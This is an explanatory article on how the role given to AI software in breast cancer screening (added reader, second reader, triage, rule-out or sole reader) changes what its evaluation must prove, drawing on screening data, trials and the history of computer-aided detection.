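# How an AI system's role in screening changes what its evaluation must prove

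## How does screening work, and what jobs can an AI be given in it?

Breast cancer screening is the regular X-ray examination of women who have no symptoms, to find cancers while they are small and easier to treat. Many European countries run it as a public programme. The health service invites every woman within an age range, takes X-ray pictures of her breasts (a mammogram) and has specialists check them for signs of cancer. England invites women every three years from 50 until their 71st birthday, and Norway invites them every two years from 50 to 69. Several companies now sell artificial intelligence (AI) software that scores the same pictures by how suspicious they look.

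A programme can use that software in different ways. It can show the score to the people who already read the mammograms, or have the AI replace one of them. It can use the scores to decide which mammograms get a second look, or send out results that no person has checked. The software may be identical in every case, but its errors have different consequences, so a study has to show different things before anyone should rely on it.

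### One mammogram, from X-ray to result

Norway's breast screening programme is a good example because the country's cancer registry records each step. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women through the programme. Two radiologists, doctors who specialise in interpreting medical images, independently assess every examination and score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). Each radiologist's assessment is called a reading, and the use of two independent readings is called double reading. If both radiologists score both breasts 1, the woman gets a normal result and waits for her next invitation. If either radiologist gives a score of 2 or more, the examination goes to a consensus discussion, where the radiologists decide whether to dismiss the finding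 or recall the woman for further tests. A third radiologist joins if they cannot agree.

About 50,000 examinations went to the discussion, where the radiologists dismissed some 30,000. They recalled 4.1% of all the women screened, and 3,024 of the recalled women had cancer. In 23% of these cancers, one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal.

If only one of two radiologists catches 23% of the cancers the pair finds, removing one radiologist at random would lose about half of that share, because either may be the one who missed the cancer. Dutch figures fit this well. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 screens, the first radiologist's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses and the two radiologists' recalls together led to 698. The second reader added about 12% of the total, but 530 more women without cancer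 were recalled. Any AI that replaces the second reader has to make up for roughly that 12%.

Local rules differ in ways that matter for AI. England's *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024) makes double reading mandatory but lets each service decide whether the second reader can see the first one's decision. Services may settle disagreements through a panel or a single third reader, a step called arbitration, and some also send cases that both readers flagged. The guidance notes that arbitration can reduce needless recalls but cannot make the reading more sensitive, because mammograms that both readers passed are not sent to it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) points out that most screening in the United States relies on one reader. There is therefore usually no second reader for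 an AI to replace there.

Recalled women have a second stage of tests. Under England's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* (2026), this usually involves more X-ray views and an ultrasound scan, a physical examination and, if something still looks wrong, a biopsy, in which a needle removes a little tissue for the laboratory. Most recalled women do not have cancer, and according to the guidance, the recall itself causes significant anxiety. In the Dutch figures, 3,540 recalls led to 1,372 biopsies and 698 cancer diagnoses.

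Women with normal results wait for the next round of screening. Some will notice a lump or another symptom in the meantime. A cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due is called an interval cancer. English services find about 9 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, and about 3 more per 1,000 appear in the interval, according to *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024). When specialists review the earlier mammograms, about 80% of the interval cancers are not visible. Another 13% show signs so faint that most readers would have judged the mammogram normal, and the remaining 7% show signs that most readers would have caught. Programmes count all interval cancers, whether or not they were visible earlier, because they have little other information about what happened to women with normal results.

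### Counting hits and misses

In an invented population of 100,000 women, 600 have a cancer that will be diagnosed either at this screen or before the next one. The programme recalls 3,000 women and finds cancer in 480 of them. The other 120 cancers are diagnosed later, as interval cancers. All the usual measures can be calculated from these numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | In this population |
|---|---|---|
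| Sensitivity | Share of women with cancer whom screening finds | 480 of 600, or 80% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer who get a normal result | 96,880 of 99,400, or 97.5% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of recalled women who have cancer | 480 of 3,000, or 16% |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found by screening per 1,000 women screened | 4.8 |
| Recall rate | Share of screened women called back | 3% |
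| Interval cancer rate | Interval cancers per 1,000 women screened | 1.2 |

Cancer is so rare in this population that accuracy is almost useless as a measure. Software that labelled every mammogram normal would be right 99.4% of the time. Specificity can also mislead, because a small drop has a large effect. A fall from 97.5% to 96.5% means that 994 more women without cancer are recalled, which is more than the total number of cancers in the population, and it lowers the positive predictive value from 16% to 12%.

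Misses are even harder to count, because on the day of the screen they look like correct normal results. Suppose a new way of reading raised the number of interval cancers in a study by a tenth, from 120 to 132. Chance alone moves such a count by about 11 in either direction (the square root of 120), so the study would most likely not detect the rise. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need around 1.4 million women in each of its two groups. Researchers would then have to wait two or three years for the interval cancers to appear.

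Cancers found at screening are more numerous and are known sooner, but the counts are still imprecise. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) calculate that 10,000 screens yield about 50 cancers, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.14 percentage points either way, or a range of 36 to 64 cancers. They consider that precise enough to benchmark a programme, and it may be, but a loss of one cancer in four would fit within that range. Results for smaller groups of women can be imprecise even in a large study. Kelly and colleagues had 115,973 women in their British study, 98.3% of whom still had no cancer diagnosis after 39 months, and many of their subgroup results remained very uncertain. When they ran the software alongside live screening, the figures varied so much from week to week that a real change in performance would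 have been hard to detect.

There are thousands of false alarms, and further tests settle most cases within weeks, but some apparent false alarms may have been early sightings of cancer. Of the 911 interval cancers in the Norwegian data, 59 arose in women whom the programme had recalled and then cleared. Another 117 arose in women whose findings the consensus discussion had dismissed, and those women had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer compared with women whom both radiologists had scored as normal. AI makes false alarms harder to label correctly, because it may mark a cancer that no radiologist would yet call. If the discussion dismisses the mark, it counts as a false alarm until the tumour becomes apparent.

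A sensitivity figure also means little unless the reader knows which cancers it counts. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) report two sensitivities for the same reading arrangement, neither of them wrong. Sensitivity was 92% when they counted only the cancers that screening had originally found, and 49% when they also counted interval cancers and those found at the next round three years later.

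Screening is meant to prevent deaths, but none of these measures directly shows whether it does, and deaths take many years to count. England's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* (2024) describes cancer detection as a surrogate, used because the programme has no up-to-date mortality figures.

### What "no worse" means

A programme that wants AI in order to save work needs good evidence that the AI will not find many fewer cancers, but it does not need the AI to find more. No study can prove that two methods are exactly equal, so researchers fix in advance the largest loss at which they would still call the new method no worse, known as the non-inferiority margin. For example, if present practice finds 480 of the 600 cancers and the margin is 5 percentage points of sensitivity, the new method passes only if the data rule out its finding fewer than 450.

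The margin is a judgement, and it can allow a larger loss than it seems to. Warren and colleagues set theirs at 5% for both sensitivity and specificity. On their broad count, which included the later cancers, the human readers had a sensitivity of only 48%, so a loss of 5 points would have been about a tenth of the cancers those readers caught. A 5-point loss of specificity would be worse, adding 4,970 recalls to the existing 3,000 in the invented population. The measured differences in their study were far from either limit, but readers can learn that only from the confidence interval, the range of differences that the data leave plausible, and not from the word "noninferior".

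### Five jobs for the same software

Screening programmes want AI for two reasons, which favour giving it different jobs. The first is to find more cancers, since people miss some that their colleagues see (the 23% mentioned earlier) and software might catch some of those. The second is to save labour. English services screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). About 99 women in 100 therefore had no cancer found, and under double reading two people looked at each of their mammograms. The median Norwegian radiologist reads about 3,000 examinations a year, of which about 19 lead to a cancer diagnosis at Norwegian rates. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the United Kingdom's shortage of consultant radiologists at 32% and projects that it will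 reach 40% by 2030. A programme that mainly wants to find more cancers can add AI without changing what its readers do, but one that wants to save labour has to have people do fewer readings.

Most of these jobs depend on a threshold, the score above which an examination counts as abnormal or high-risk.

| Role | What the AI decides | Who still looks | Who can catch its mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
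| Added reader | Nothing alone; it offers marks or a score, or asks for another look | Every human reader, as before | The human readers for a missed cancer; the readers or the consensus discussion for a false alarm |
| Second reader | One of the two votes, normal or abnormal | One person on every examination, and others when a case goes to discussion | The remaining human reader for a missed cancer; the discussion for a false alarm |
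| Triage | How many people read the examination | One person for low scores, two for high scores | The single reader, if a cancer gets a low score |
| Rule-out | Which examinations are normal without a human reading | Nobody for those examinations; one or two people for the rest | Nobody for a missed cancer, until symptoms or the next round |
| Sole reader | The screening result of every examination | Nobody before the result goes out | Nobody for a missed cancer, until symptoms or the next round; the recall clinic for a false alarm |

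The last column lists who is in a position to catch a mistake, which is no promise that they will.

Published studies do not always divide the jobs this way. Sossavi and colleagues use "triage" both for schemes that give a low-scoring mammogram one reader instead of two and for what they call gate-keeper schemes, in which no person reads the low-scoring mammograms. It is clearer to call only the first kind triage and the second rule-out, because a person still reads the mammogram of a cancer the AI missed under triage but not under rule-out. Some of the schemes they review combine jobs, so that the AI clears the lowest-scoring mammograms, recalls the highest-scoring by itself and leaves the middle to people. Even "second reader" is an incomplete description without saying who settles a disagreement. In most of the studies they found, a human did, but in a few simulations an abnormal reading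 from either the radiologist or the AI was enough for a recall.

Bodies that write screening guidelines have begun to judge each of AI's possible jobs separately. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest adding AI support to double reading but advise against replacing double reading with a single reader supported by AI. The guideline group rates the evidence for both suggestions as very low in certainty. The European Society of Breast Imaging's position is less clear. Writing for the society in *ESR Essentials*, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) call AI an optional aid that radiologists may always overrule, but they also see potential for it to replace one of two readers at least in part.

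Italy has gone further than the Commission. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening* reports that the country's new guidelines suggest using AI for triage, to choose which mammograms get two human readers and which get one. They also favour adding AI to double reading, but advise against using it as the second reader. Both triage and a second-reader AI can leave a mammogram with only one human reader, but triage keeps two for the most suspicious mammograms, while a second-reader AI replaces one of them on every mammogram.

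## Why can one accuracy figure not settle every role?

Doctors faced this problem long before AI, whenever someone had to decide where a new blood test or scan belonged among the existing tests. *Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) describes three possible roles. A replacement test takes the place of an existing one. A triage test comes first, and only patients with a certain result go on to the existing test. An add-on test comes after the existing tests, to find disease they missed or to identify their false alarms.

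Bossuyt and colleagues' triage examples include the Ottawa ankle rules, a checklist for suspected fractures. A patient who tests negative can skip the X-ray. The checklist may well be less accurate than an X-ray, but the hospital mainly needs to know how many fractures the checklist would miss and how many X-rays it would avoid. If doctors used the checklist instead of X-rays, its accuracy would be the same, but they would put many patients with sprained ankles in plaster. Bossuyt and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare whole testing strategies, with and without the new test in its intended place.

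AI's roles in screening fit this scheme fairly well, though the terms differ. An AI used as an added reader is an add-on test, and one used as the sole reader is a replacement. A second-reader AI is also a replacement, but for only one of two readings, so its value depends on the person who does the other. Rule-out is what Bossuyt and colleagues call triage, because people read only the examinations that the AI passes on. In breast screening, "triage" refers to a milder arrangement in which at least one person reads every examination, and their scheme has no separate name for it.

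### Two readers who each find 70%

Take the invented population of 100,000 women with 600 cancers, and suppose that each of two readers finds 70% of the cancers, or 420. An examination goes forward if either reader flags it. The two sensitivity figures do not determine how many cancers the pair finds. If the readers' misses are independent, the second reader catches 70% of the 180 cancers that the first one missed, and together they find 546. If they miss exactly the same 180, the second reader adds nothing and they find 420. For anything in between,

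cancers found together = 546 − 126*r*

where *r* is the correlation between their misses, 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. (The chance that both readers miss a given cancer is 0.3 × 0.3 + *r* × 0.3 × 0.7, which comes to 54 + 126*r* of the 600.) The invented programme finds 480 cancers. Two such readers would manage that with a correlation of about 0.5, leaving aside any cancers that the consensus discussion dismisses. Some correlation is likely among human readers, since a faint tumour is faint whoever is looking.

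If an AI replaces the second reader, a programme that chooses a product on sensitivity alone could choose the wrong one. Suppose one product finds only 60% of the cancers, but its misses are independent of the remaining reader's. Together they find 528 cancers, 48 more than the present 480. A rival product finds 75%, but the remaining reader also misses every cancer that it misses, so that pair finds 450, 30 fewer than at present.

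Evidence on how often AI and people miss the same cancers is patchy. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which AI and human readings had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those people missed, so the two may well miss different kinds of tumour. Because the sample included only disagreements, it cannot show how often both miss the same cancer. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists and an AI read the same mammograms. The AI was the only reader to flag 19 of the 269 cancers they found. The number of cancers all three missed is unknown, and the correlation between AI and human misses depends on it.

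*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared an AI with radiologists as first readers, with a human second reader making the final decision. The AI and the average radiologist had similar sensitivity as first readers, at 83.6% and 84.3%, but final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. The first readers' sensitivities did not predict this gap, which could come from both readers missing the same cancers or from second readers treating an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's.

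### One threshold in five jobs

The role also determines what happens after a miss. Suppose an AI scores 60,000 of the 100,000 examinations below its threshold, and these include 18 of the 600 cancers, or 3%. At that threshold, the AI's sensitivity is 97% and its specificity is about 60%, whatever the programme does with the result.

If the programme uses the AI for rule-out, nobody reads those 60,000 examinations, which saves 120,000 of the 200,000 human readings. Eighteen of the women in this group have cancer, but double reading would not have found all 18. It currently finds 80% of cancers, so if the low-scoring ones are as easy to see as the rest, rule-out misses about 14 that readers would have found. They are probably harder to see, and if readers would have found only a third of them, it misses only 6 such cancers.

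Under triage, one person still reads the 60,000 examinations below the threshold. A single reader finds 70% of the 18 cancers among them where a pair would find 80%, so the programme misses about two more cancers and saves 60,000 readings. The same AI would be unworkable as a second reader, because under Norwegian rules all 40,000 examinations above the threshold would go to the consensus discussion, to which Norway's radiologists now send about one in ten examinations. As sole reader, it would recall 40,000 women instead of 3,000. As an added reader, it would not directly cause any cancers to be missed, but it would flag so many mammograms, 40,000, that radiologists would probably soon learn to ignore it.

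No sensible programme would use one threshold for all five jobs. Changing the threshold changes the sensitivity and specificity, so a figure from one job does not describe another. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. The AUC is not much help here because it also reflects thresholds that no programme would use. Two products can have the same AUC even though one leaves fewer cancers among its low scores, which suits rule-out, and the other has fewer false alarms among its high scores, which suits a second reader.

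### The people further down the line

Even the right threshold determines only what the AI flags, and people decide what to do about most flags. Warren and colleagues had 22 readers arbitrate the disagreements in their study instead of guessing how arbitration would have gone, and most of the apparent gain in early detection from using AI disappeared. Before arbitration, one person plus AI had flagged 32.4% of the 136 cancers that later appeared between screening rounds, and two people had flagged 15.4%. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% (12 women) and 5.9% (8 women).

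The arbitrators had some reason to overrule the AI. Of the cancers the AI flagged and the arbitrators dismissed, 84 had a recorded location, and in 36 of those the AI had not marked the right place. Sensitivity calculated per woman still counts those 36 as successes, because the AI flagged a woman who had cancer.

In one study, replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of ordinary readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%. Recalls also matter, because assessing recalled women takes a much larger workforce than reading X-rays, according to UK NSC (2023), the committee that advises Britain's health service on screening. An AI that reduces readings but adds recalls could therefore increase a service's total work.

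Sossavi and colleagues pooled their 13 studies by role and found that detection hardly varied. It was 0.98 times that of ordinary double reading where AI replaced one reader, and 1.02 times where AI sorted examinations, a group that mixes triage with rule-out. Recalls fell by 11% in the sorting schemes, but where AI replaced a reader the change ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The comparison is rough, because the AI products and the screening programmes also differed. The sorting studies had also set their thresholds to keep each programme's existing sensitivity, which partly explains why detection was similar.

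*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on the GEMINI study in the United Kingdom, which comes closer to isolating the effect of AI's role because its researchers assessed AI in several workflows. Their main workflow found 10.4% more cancers without increasing recalls and could save up to 31% of the workload. Other workflows could save more work, and the researchers suggest that each site choose one according to what it most wants to improve.

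### What each role has to prove

If an AI saves work and screening still finds the same cancers, evidence about accuracy can provide much of the support for using it, because doctors already know what treating those cancers achieves. If the AI finds extra cancers, accuracy evidence alone can't show that finding them helps patients. Staub, Lord and colleagues, in *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, use the example of a newer type of scan for blood clots in the lungs to warn that a more sensitive test may pick up milder disease, for which treatment might do more harm than good. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* splits the claim that finding more cases helps patients into two assumptions. The first is that the new test finds more true cases, which an accuracy study can check. The second is that treating the additional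 cases does more good than harm, which requires evidence of how those patients would fare.

In breast screening, an extra cancer detected may be an aggressive tumour that would have appeared as a lump a year later, or a slow-growing one that would never have troubled the woman. Both raise the cancer detection rate by the same amount. The *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022) therefore treats sensitivity as insufficient without information on interval cancers and the kinds of disease the AI detects.

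| Role | Claim | Comparator | Main endpoint | Most dangerous error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added reader | People find more cancers that matter when they have the AI's help | The same number of human readers without AI | Cancer detection rate and recalls, then interval cancers | A cancer the AI leaves unmarked and a reassured reader passes |
| Second reader | One person plus AI finds no fewer cancers than two people | Double reading, including the consensus discussion | Cancers found after the discussion, with recalls and the number of discussions | A cancer that the AI and the remaining reader both miss |
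| Triage | One human reading is enough for low-scoring examinations | Two human readings of every examination | Interval cancers, with cancer detection rate and readings saved | A low-scoring cancer that the single reader misses and a second would have caught |
| Rule-out | Low-scoring examinations hold very few cancers that people would have found | Ordinary human reading of those same examinations | Cancers among the AI's normal results that people would have caught, then interval cancers | A low-scoring cancer that was plain to the human eye |
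| Sole reader | The AI's results are good enough to act on without a human reading | The service people would otherwise get, which may be no screening at all | Sensitivity and specificity against a reliable reference test | A kind of disease that the AI misses every time, with no reader to notice |

### What each kind of study can show

Nearly all of these endpoints depend on knowing who had cancer, and only recalled women have the tests that would show it. Giving everyone else a biopsy would be indefensible, so researchers wait for later diagnoses. AIMS, the project behind the study by Warren and colleagues, counts a woman as having had cancer if a biopsy confirms it within 39 months of her screen, according to its ISRCTN registry entry. It counts her as free of cancer if that screen and the next one, at least 31 months later, were both negative. Like any count of interval cancers, the resulting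 cancer count includes some tumours that nobody could have seen at the first screen.

Researchers can compare the sensitivity of two methods without knowing how many cancers both missed. If they test both methods on the same mammograms, the unknown total is the same for both, so it drops out when they divide one sensitivity by the other. A method that finds 528 cancers is 1.1 times as sensitive as one that finds 480, whether the population has 600 cancers or 700. Bossuyt and colleagues use similar reasoning to reduce the number of patients who need further tests. To see which cancers rule-out would miss, for instance, researchers can focus on women whom the AI cleared but the human readers flagged.

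The cheapest design is a retrospective simulation, in which researchers run the AI on old mammograms and estimate what would have happened if it had been used. It puts no patient at risk, and years of follow-up may already exist. But nobody acted on the AI's output at the time, so the researchers have to assume how people would have responded. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) used a fixed rule. Where the AI disagreed with the original first reader, they used the original arbitration decision if there was one, and otherwise the original second reader's opinion. This meant they always dismissed the AI's flag if both people had passed the mammogram, so their simulated pathway could never find a cancer that both had missed, however good the AI was.

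A study's choice of cases can exclude interval cancers. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated a form of rule-out using only cancers originally found by screening and women whose follow-up confirmed a normal result. This can show which known cancers the AI would have discarded, but it leaves out the interval cancers it might have caught. Even when a retrospective study includes everyone, the original readers' decisions determined who had a biopsy and who had only follow-up. The UK National Screening Committee calls this differential verification and regards most retrospective studies as biased because of it.

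In a reader study, radiologists read a set of old mammograms with and without AI. Researchers usually enrich the set with cancers, because otherwise each radiologist would have to read thousands of normal examinations to see a few dozen cancers. Reader studies are useful for observing how people respond to the AI's marks, but they predict rates in a real programme poorly, because radiologists read differently when they know they are being tested and no patient is waiting for the result (the laboratory effect). In the cancer-enriched double-reading study, performance at a realistic cancer rate would have meant recalling 168 women per 1,000 with a human first reader and 208 with the AI, compared with 41 in Norway. Reader studies can also overstate the AI's advantage over people. Schiaffino and colleagues cite a review in which AI clearly outperformed radiologists in reader studies of ordinary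 mammograms, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.81, but performed about as well as radiologists when compared with the original readings of consecutive screening patients.

ScreenTrustCAD used a paired design in live screening. Two radiologists and the AI read every mammogram without seeing one another's assessments, and any mammogram flagged by at least one of them went to a consensus discussion. This let Dembrower and colleagues compare two radiologists, one radiologist plus AI, AI alone and all three together. Because every strategy was tested on the same women, chance differences between groups could not distort the result, and the study needed fewer participants than a randomised trial would have. However, the discussions differed somewhat from what they would have been under each strategy alone, because their members could see the AI's marks and knew when two colleagues had found nothing.

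A paired study cannot compare interval cancers between strategies, because each woman has only one medical history. The 19 women whose cancer only the AI flagged were recalled and diagnosed, so nobody can find out whether two radiologists working without AI would have left any one of them with an interval cancer, a cancer found at her next screen, or a slow tumour that was never found. A woman whom all three readers passed, and who later found a cancerous lump, counts as an interval cancer under every strategy. Longer follow-up does not help, because all four strategies share the same set of interval cancers.

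Data from routine use cover many screens under real working conditions, but usually don't allow a clean comparison. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI-assisted reading. A before-and-after difference like this also reflects anything else that changed, such as the equipment, the staff or the women screened.

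A randomised trial assigns different women to each strategy, so interval cancers can be counted separately for each. Bossuyt and colleagues prefer this design when two tests interfere with each other, or when researchers want to study how practitioners act or what happens to patients. AI in screening often meets all of these conditions. For example, a radiologist who has seen the AI's score cannot then read the mammogram independently of it. For similar reasons, Sweden's MASAI trial used randomisation to test triage.

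Testing each role separately requires a large trial. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes EDITH, a British trial that plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. The trial randomly assigns whole clinic days to ordinary double reading, AI as second reader or AI triage, and compares each AI role separately with double reading. The first analysis will cover cancers found and women recalled. An AI role will count as no worse on recalls if it adds no more than 2 per 1,000 women. Interval cancers will be analysed later, after more than three years of follow-up or a second round of screening.

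With 220,000 women in each group and England's rate of about 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, EDITH should record about 660 interval cancers in the double-reading group. It would then have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 16% in interval cancers in either AI group. That chance would be somewhat lower after adjusting for similarities among women screened on the same day.

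## What must be shown when AI is added and no person is removed?

Adding AI to the existing readers looks like the safest of the five roles because every human reading stays in place. If people read exactly as before, the AI can help by pointing out cancers they missed, and the worst it can do is waste their time and cause some needless recalls. An evaluation must therefore show that finding the extra cancers is worth the extra recalls, and that people read at least as well with the AI's advice as without it. The United States began using an older kind of software in this role on a national scale in 1998, and most clinics had adopted it before anyone had good evidence on either point.

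### Computer-aided detection in the United States

In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker, a $179,500 computer-aided detection (CAD) workstation that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. The radiologist read the mammogram first, then looked at the marks and decided whether to reconsider. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998), the maker's research suggested that radiologists overlook as many as 15% of breast cancers and that the software detects up to 85% of those. Edward Sickles, who ran breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, called the system "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist".

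The approval of a rival product, Second Look, shows where such estimates came from. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) describes a study of 377 mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal or benign, from women who were later found to have cancer. Three radiologists reread them without knowing where the cancer had appeared, and in 177 cases at least one asked for further tests at the right spot. The software marked 111 of those 177. Since a mark helps only if a radiologist acts on it, the researchers weighted each marked cancer by the share of the three who had wanted tests there, which reduced the 111 to about 80. They divided this by 306, the largest number of cancers that could have been visible on the earlier mammograms, and concluded that Second Look would cut missed cancers by at least 26%.

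In a separate study, ten radiologists read 3,946 new mammograms and recorded their decisions before and after seeing the software's marks. They asked for further tests on 657 women before and 677 after, an increase the FDA considered insignificant. The estimates of benefit and of additional testing therefore came from different studies, and neither study counted the cancers that radiologists actually found with the software's help.

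In an early clinical study with encouraging results, Freer and Ulissey had radiologists read the mammograms of 12,860 women, first without the software's marks and then with them. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reports that the marks raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49 and the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%.

Payment seems to have influenced the adoption of CAD more than any of these studies did. Radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

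In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice. They examined 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002, when seven of the facilities introduced CAD. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that CAD led to 32% more women being recalled and 20% more biopsies. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to NEJM Clinician. Any increase in cancer detection was too small to distinguish from chance. If it was real, Fenton's group estimated, there were 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each additional cancer found.

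CAD's defenders could point to a 2008 study led by Gromet, which found that CAD increased a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. In addition, Fenton's data came from the film mammography era, when radiologists were still getting used to the software.

Lehman and colleagues answered both complaints about Fenton's data. They used digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 and compared 495,818 read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

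| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 screens | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 screens, within a year | 0.76 | 0.62 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. A more worrying result came from the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, a significant difference. This result deserves some caution, as Lehman and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody assigned the mammograms at random and CAD may have been used on the harder ones. The 45,990 readings without CAD also probably included only about 230 cancers.

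By then Medicare was paying about $7 per examination for CAD and many private insurers were paying over $20, for a total of more than $400 million a year. Lehman and colleagues found no extra cancers with CAD. Even under the most optimistic estimate, one extra cancer per 1,000 women, the fees would have come to between $7,000 and $20,000 per extra cancer.

### Why the early evidence misled

Much of the early evidence measured whether the software marked cancers, but the benefit depended on what radiologists did with the marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on the most optimistic estimate, a radiologist would have had to act on the one useful mark while dismissing between 2,000 and 4,000 false ones. The Second Look study could not show how hard it is to pick out the useful mark, because all of its old mammograms came from women who later had cancer.

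The three radiologists in that study also seem to have been much more suspicious than they would have been in a clinic. At least one of them asked for further tests in 313 of the 377 cases, and in 136 of those, none of them chose the place where the cancer later appeared. The FDA called the 26% a minimum because a mark might have alerted the three to cancers they had overlooked, but that holds only if radiologists in a clinic are as ready to ask for further tests as those three were.

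When the same radiologist reads a mammogram before and after seeing the CAD marks, the first reading may not show what the radiologist would do without CAD. A radiologist who knows that the computer is about to check the mammogram may search it less carefully, or may search more carefully because researchers are watching. The ten radiologists who tested Second Look asked for further tests on 13.3% of women in the months before the study and on 16.6% during it, before seeing any marks. The FDA took this increase as natural variation, large enough to make the effect of CAD look trivial. It could equally mean that taking part changed how the radiologists read.

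One reader study did contain a warning that CAD could lead to many extra recalls for each extra cancer found. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them mammograms from women who later had interval cancers. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, and their recalls of women without cancer rose from 17% to 24%. This trade-off looks better in the study than it would in ordinary screening, because a quarter of the study's cases were cancers. Among 1,000 ordinary women, with England's rate of about 3 interval cancers, the same changes would mean about 70 more recalls and 0.3 more cancers found, or over 200 extra recalls per extra cancer. Fenton's estimate from real clinics was of the same order.

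The current American regulation, reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, requires a maker to prove that its software improves readers' performance, but still accepts a reader study as proof. In a 2015 commentary adapted by MDedge, Fenton argued for a stricter approach, in which large studies must show that a new medical technology works in practice before there is broad investment in it.

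### One radiologist with newer AI

The failure of CAD does not settle what today's software can do, because the newer software is trained on very large collections of mammograms and makes far fewer false marks. Its best result with a single reader comes from AI-STREAM, a prospective multicentre study in South Korea's national programme, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports detection rates of 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, or one extra cancer for about every 1,450 women, with no significant change in recalls. This is a better trade-off between detection and recalls than CAD ever achieved in ordinary practice, but it does not yet show whether the extra cancers would have caused harm.

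American results are mixed. Allegretto reported in March 2026 that Emily Ambinder and colleagues at Johns Hopkins Medicine found no significant change in detection or recalls when single readers used an AI tool in practice. A much larger study, with 95 radiologists, found a gain. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that general radiologists using AI reached detection rates close to those of breast specialists.

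In the larger study, however, the software also sent suspicious mammograms for an additional review if the first radiologist had not recalled the woman, according to its maker, DeepHealth. The "safety net" in Germany's PRAIM study worked in much the same way. Some of the gain may therefore come from the additional review. To separate its effect from the AI's, researchers would have to give the same number of additional reviews to mammograms chosen in some other way.

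### A third reader after two people

When two people already read every mammogram, they find most of the visible cancers, so an AI has less to add. The largest reported gain in this setting is hard to attribute entirely to the AI. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) compared 11,998 women in Córdoba, Spain, whose two readers could see the AI's marks, with 11,998 similar women from the year before. The readers found 108 cancers with AI and 70 without, and recalled about 80 more women. That would mean nearly half of the extra recalls revealed a cancer, compared with about one in nine of the programme's recalls the year before. The comparison year began on 15 March 2020, as Spain entered its first Covid lockdown, and delayed screening may have left more cancers to find in the following year.

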